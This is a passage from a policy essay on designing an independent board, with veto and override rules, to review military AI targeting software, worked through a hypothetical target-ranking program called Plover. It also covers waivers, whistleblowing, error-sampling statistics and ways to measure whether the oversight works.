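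### Legal basis and members

A company can sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is a claim for breach of contract. Such a claim would deter a defence ministry less, because the board would have to sue over a secret weapon and taxpayers would pay any damages.

A board or approval step could realistically be based on either a minister's order or a statute. A minister can issue or withdraw an order quickly. Britain's defence panel had no firmer basis than an order, and the ministry reportedly replaced the panel in 2026. A statute is harder to undo, but its definitions go out of date and legislators may take years to amend them.

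A board created by statute is not necessarily independent. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for more advanced AI. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs will co-chair it, and most other members will also be senior insiders.

Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. A public body that did this could obstruct elected ministers for decades without voters having any say in its membership. A cross-party committee of the legislature could appoint the members instead, though the parties might deadlock and leave seats empty. With a single six-year term, no member would need a minister's goodwill to stay on. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for how a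 member decided a case.

In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose an independent defence board with experts on AI, military ethics, international law, civil rights and the ministry's own procedures, partly because a ministry without one can leave hard ethical choices to project staff who lack the expertise to make them. They also want seats for civil society, organisations such as the ICRC, and technology providers. The members would talk until they reached recommendations that everyone could accept as fair.

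That might work for the board Taddeo and colleagues designed, which would write general guidelines. But if a board that approves products decided by consensus, a supplier could block the rejection of its own software, so suppliers should give evidence but not vote. The ICRC might not want a vote either, since it has to deal with both sides in a war. A board for targeting software would also need a statistician and someone who has compiled target files and knows how they go wrong.

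The Government Digital Service panel, which advises on AI in civilian government, has an independent chair and outside members such as a trade union official, the founder of the parenting website Mumsnet and the head of Girlguiding. Ministers attend its meetings, and the service plans to publish the minutes online. A defence ministry could adopt the independent chair and the ministers' attendance immediately. It could not publish full minutes about a secret weapon, and it would have a much narrower choice of members because they would all need security clearance. The civilian panel only advises, so it is not a model for a board with a veto.

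Members also need time and money. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram, has part-time members and a budget of $20 million a year. Britain expected two hours a quarter from its defence panel. The state is the obvious source of funding for a defence board, because a private donor would be paying for influence over secret decisions, though Schuett and colleagues consider state funding implausible for a company's board. The legislature could commit the money several years ahead, as Meta does through a trust, but it would then have less control over a board that wasted it.

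### What the board may see

Managers can bias a board by withholding facts or burying them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that members also gather information themselves, through document requests, trusted employees and informal conversations. In a defence ministry, an official who discussed a classified system informally might be committing a crime. Hiring an outside audit firm is also harder, because its staff would need security clearances.

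The board would need a legal right to raw material, including test results, images that the software misread, and records of past mistakes, because a ministry's summary can leave out the cases that matter. But a leak becomes more likely if every member can see everything. A small staff with security clearance could examine the data instead, though members would then depend on that staff much as they would have depended on the ministry.

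Whoever grants security clearances can remove a critic from the board by withdrawing that person's clearance. A separate vetting body, with a right of appeal to a judge, would make this harder, but the ministry might sometimes have to share secrets with people it doesn't trust.

### What the board reviews, and how much power it has

The simplest trigger for a review is a label such as "autonomous weapon". However, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the spread of modern AI into more kinds of military work is now a more urgent problem than autonomy itself. A trigger based on function would instead cover any software that affects which targets people attack or in what order. This might include a mapping program or a spreadsheet, so the ministry could register all such tools and send the board only those that deal with people, buildings or large numbers of targets.

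The board should also approve particular uses, because the same tool can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* suggests that Lavender and Habsora (also called Gospel) could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review, because the problem lay less in their design than in how the army used them. A board might approve a list of names for analysts who spend an hour checking each one, but refuse it for officers who spend 20 seconds.

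| Power | What the ministry must do | What the legislature gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Consider the board's opinion | Any assurance that a dangerous tool stays out of service |
| Delay | Wait, for example, 60 days before fielding the tool | Two months in which a good tool could save lives |
| Veto with an override | Get approval, or have a minister overrule the board on the record | Some speed, and certainty that a refusal will hold |
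| Absolute veto | Get approval | Elected control over the decision |

A legislature also has to decide what happens if the board misses its deadline. Counting silence as approval lets the ministry send the papers late and wait, while counting it as refusal lets members block a tool without giving a reason. The legislature could count silence as approval but start the time limit only when the board confirms that it has the evidence it asked for. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to decide anything if its voting rules require too large a majority or too many members present.

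### Overrides and emergencies

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could overrule the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. A defence minister decides alone, so something other than a vote has to make overruling difficult. Slotkin's original bill would have required the defence secretary to grant each waiver personally and in writing, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). This would make one named person responsible for each waiver, though a busy secretary may sign whatever the staff prepare.

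American legislators have proposed different rules for when the defence secretary must report a waiver. An amendment submitted to the House Armed Services Committee (2026) would allow a waiver only after the secretary reported to Congress on the scenario, the reason, how the force would monitor the weapon, and how it would reduce the risk of unintended harm. Another, filed with the House Rules Committee, would let the secretary act first against an imminent threat and report within five days. Reporting first gives legislators a chance to object, but it might take too long during an attack. A legislature could require notice before a tool is fielded but allow it afterwards in an emergency, and make every emergency waiver lapse after, say, 14 days.

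For attacks that leave no time even for a waiver, the board can agree limits in advance. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that once a higher authority had set the conditions, rules of engagement could let a warship or base under attack by a drone swarm respond without a person approving each shot. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), is stricter. It exempts time-critical defences from most of its rules only if nobody is likely to be killed or seriously hurt. The exemption would usually cover shooting down a rocket, but it would not cover an attack on the crew that launched it.

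### Publication and dissent

Schuett and colleagues say that when a company ignores its board, members can publish their decision or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can protest. Secrecy and military discipline rule out most of these responses, so the legislature would have to create substitutes. It could give any member the right to send a classified dissent to a parliamentary committee. The board could also publish yearly totals of approvals, refusals and overrides, though the public would learn little from them about whether any one decision was sensible.

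People inside the programme often know about a fault first. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, and might advise them on leaking to the press. If the material is classified, both the whistleblower and the board member who gave that advice could go to prison. Schiff's bill would instead let people who build or use military AI report concerns confidentially to oversight officials. But the defence secretary would design the procedure, and confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct". It is unclear whether this means misconduct by the person reporting or the misconduct they report, which matters to anyone risking their career by coming forward. Reporting directly to the board would be safer for them, though the board would then have to separate real faults from workplace grudges.

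### A tool that ranks targets

Suppose an army wants to use Plover, a hypothetical program that searches images and intercepted messages and ranks 300 possible targets a day. The board has a veto, which the defence minister can override. After four months of tests, the board approves Plover for finding military vehicles, weapons stores and headquarters, but not for choosing people as targets. The approval covers only one region and requires images less than seven days old.

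A separate team of analysts rechecks some of Plover's proposals. They report to the board's staff, not the commander who wants the strike. They receive a location and the claim that it is a military target, but not Plover's ranking or confidence score, and look for their own evidence, such as a new satellite image, local business listings and aid agencies' records.

| Proposed target | What happens |
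|---|---|
| A tank in open country | The commander decides, and the team rechecks a random 5% of such cases |
| A building near homes, or one with old intelligence | The team must agree before the strike |
| A launcher that is firing on troops | The commander can strike within limits the board agreed in advance, and the team reviews the strike within a day |
| A person, or anything else outside the approved uses | Nobody may use Plover without a new approval or an override |

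Plover ranks a warehouse 14th because the building apparently holds rockets, but it is near a block of flats, so the team must recheck it. An analyst finds that a food charity rented the building three weeks ago, and refuses to approve the strike. The commander can send new evidence, such as a message intercepted that morning about moving the rockets. If the team still refuses, a three-star general can overrule it by signing a statement of what the analyst found and why the strike should go ahead. A parliamentary committee receives the statement within five days, as it does for every override, including any by the minister. The committee cannot prevent deaths in the warehouse, but it can question the general and change the law.

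If 60 of the 300 daily targets are high-risk, the team checks all 60 and a random sample of 12 from the 240 low-risk ones. At 30 minutes each, the 72 checks take 36 hours, which six analysts can complete in a day if each spends six hours checking. This workload is modest, but the design leaves a serious gap. If 2% of the low-risk targets are wrong, Plover proposes about 144 wrong ones a month, and the team checks only about 7 of them. The random sample can reveal that Plover is getting worse, but the commander's staff still have to catch nearly all the individual mistakes among low-risk targets.

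### How the design could fail

The ministry could gain undue influence over the board without breaking any rule. Few people with a security clearance understand both AI and targeting, and many of them hope to work for the ministry or its suppliers again. A three-year ban on such work after leaving the board would help, but it would also deter good candidates. The rechecking team could lose its independence more gradually. Just Security warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skill and confidence to question it. If the analysts start using another program to search their sources, they may come to approve its answers without questioning them. The board could have them do some checks without the program, but this would be slower.

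Overload is easier to predict. On an opening day with 1,000 targets and the same mix of risks, the team would have 240 checks to do, which would take 120 hours. Six analysts would need more than three days. Commanders would ask for overrides, or the analysts would rush. An article on The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander with 90 seconds to act on AI recommendations that nobody can fully audit. Checking planned targets before a war would remove much of the backlog. Any high-risk strikes still in the backlog should wait until they are checked. The rules should require this in advance, because people will be reluctant to argue for waiting on the first night of a war.

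Waivers can become routine even if each one is signed. One waiver might cover a single strike or every use of Plover for six months, so the committee should count the strikes each waiver covers. The legislature could also require a tool to be suspended automatically after its third emergency waiver in a year, unless legislators vote to keep it in use. A majority loyal to the government would probably do so, but it would have to vote openly.

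A ministry might also avoid review by relabelling a tool. Schiff's bill keeps Directive 3000.09's exemptions from senior review for semi-autonomous weapons and for software that is not a weapon system, and adds one for systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. A contractor could split Plover into one program that identifies targets and another that sorts a list, then argue that neither is a weapon. A rule based on function should treat linked programs as one tool. The board also needs the right to decide whether a tool falls under its powers, which ministers would resist because boards also tend to expand their powers.

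The last problem is that software keeps changing after approval. Schiff's bill would require a new review if a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, "materially differ" from what officials approved. Like the current directive, it leaves room for developers to call an update minor. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities? (2026)* examines a hypothetical targeting program and finds no fixed point in the Pentagon's software-buying process at which anyone must verify, before development begins, that human oversight is technically possible. Meanwhile, the House defence bill would create a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

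The board could test every update to Plover on a secret set of cases. It would approve the update within hours if the results changed little, and start a new review if they changed a lot. The staff would have to keep replacing the cases, because developers might eventually learn what they contain and they would go out of date as the enemy adapted.

The random sample gives a second warning. At a 2% error rate, the team should find about 7 errors a month, or about 14 if an update doubled the rate. Suppose Plover's approval lapses whenever the team finds more than 12 in a month. Even if the analysts recognise every error they see, this rule would give a false alarm about one month in 30 and miss a doubled error rate about one month in three. A larger sample would be more reliable, but it would take analysts away from the high-risk cases.

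### Measuring whether it works

The board's staff could test the rechecking team with planted errors, as airports test baggage screeners. If the team catches 40 of 50, its success rate is 80%, but only for the kinds of error staff already know to plant, such as an old photograph. The team may learn to look for those and miss a new kind. A reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 50, so staff must also count the valid targets refused.

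The number of refusals is hard to interpret. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on autonomous weapons must list any that officials reviewed but did not approve, and must be unclassified apart from an optional annex, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported when the requirement was still in a bill. An empty list would be as ambiguous as the low refusal rates of the judges who approve surveillance. The board should also record what developers changed or withdrew after its questions. That record could mislead too, because a developer who expects to bargain may add a bad feature to give it up later.

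An average can obscure the long delays that matter. If 99 checks take half an hour each and one takes three days, the average is about 73 minutes, which doesn't show whether a rocket launcher escaped during the three-day check. Commanders may also stop submitting targets they expect the team to refuse, and the delay would then appear to fall. The staff should measure the delay from when someone first proposes a target and record what happened to targets that were withdrawn or not struck.

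The most important result is fewer civilian deaths, but as with the American drone strikes, it is hard to attribute a fall in deaths to any one safeguard. Better investigation can also make a safer force look worse. If investigators found 10 of 40 harmful strikes last year and 18 of 30 this year, the recorded number would rise by 80% even though the true number fell by a quarter. Schiff's bill would require a report to Congress every six months on civilian casualties and how well human oversight worked. The defence secretary would write it, so someone outside the department should check it against hospital records, satellite images and the work of groups such as Airwars.
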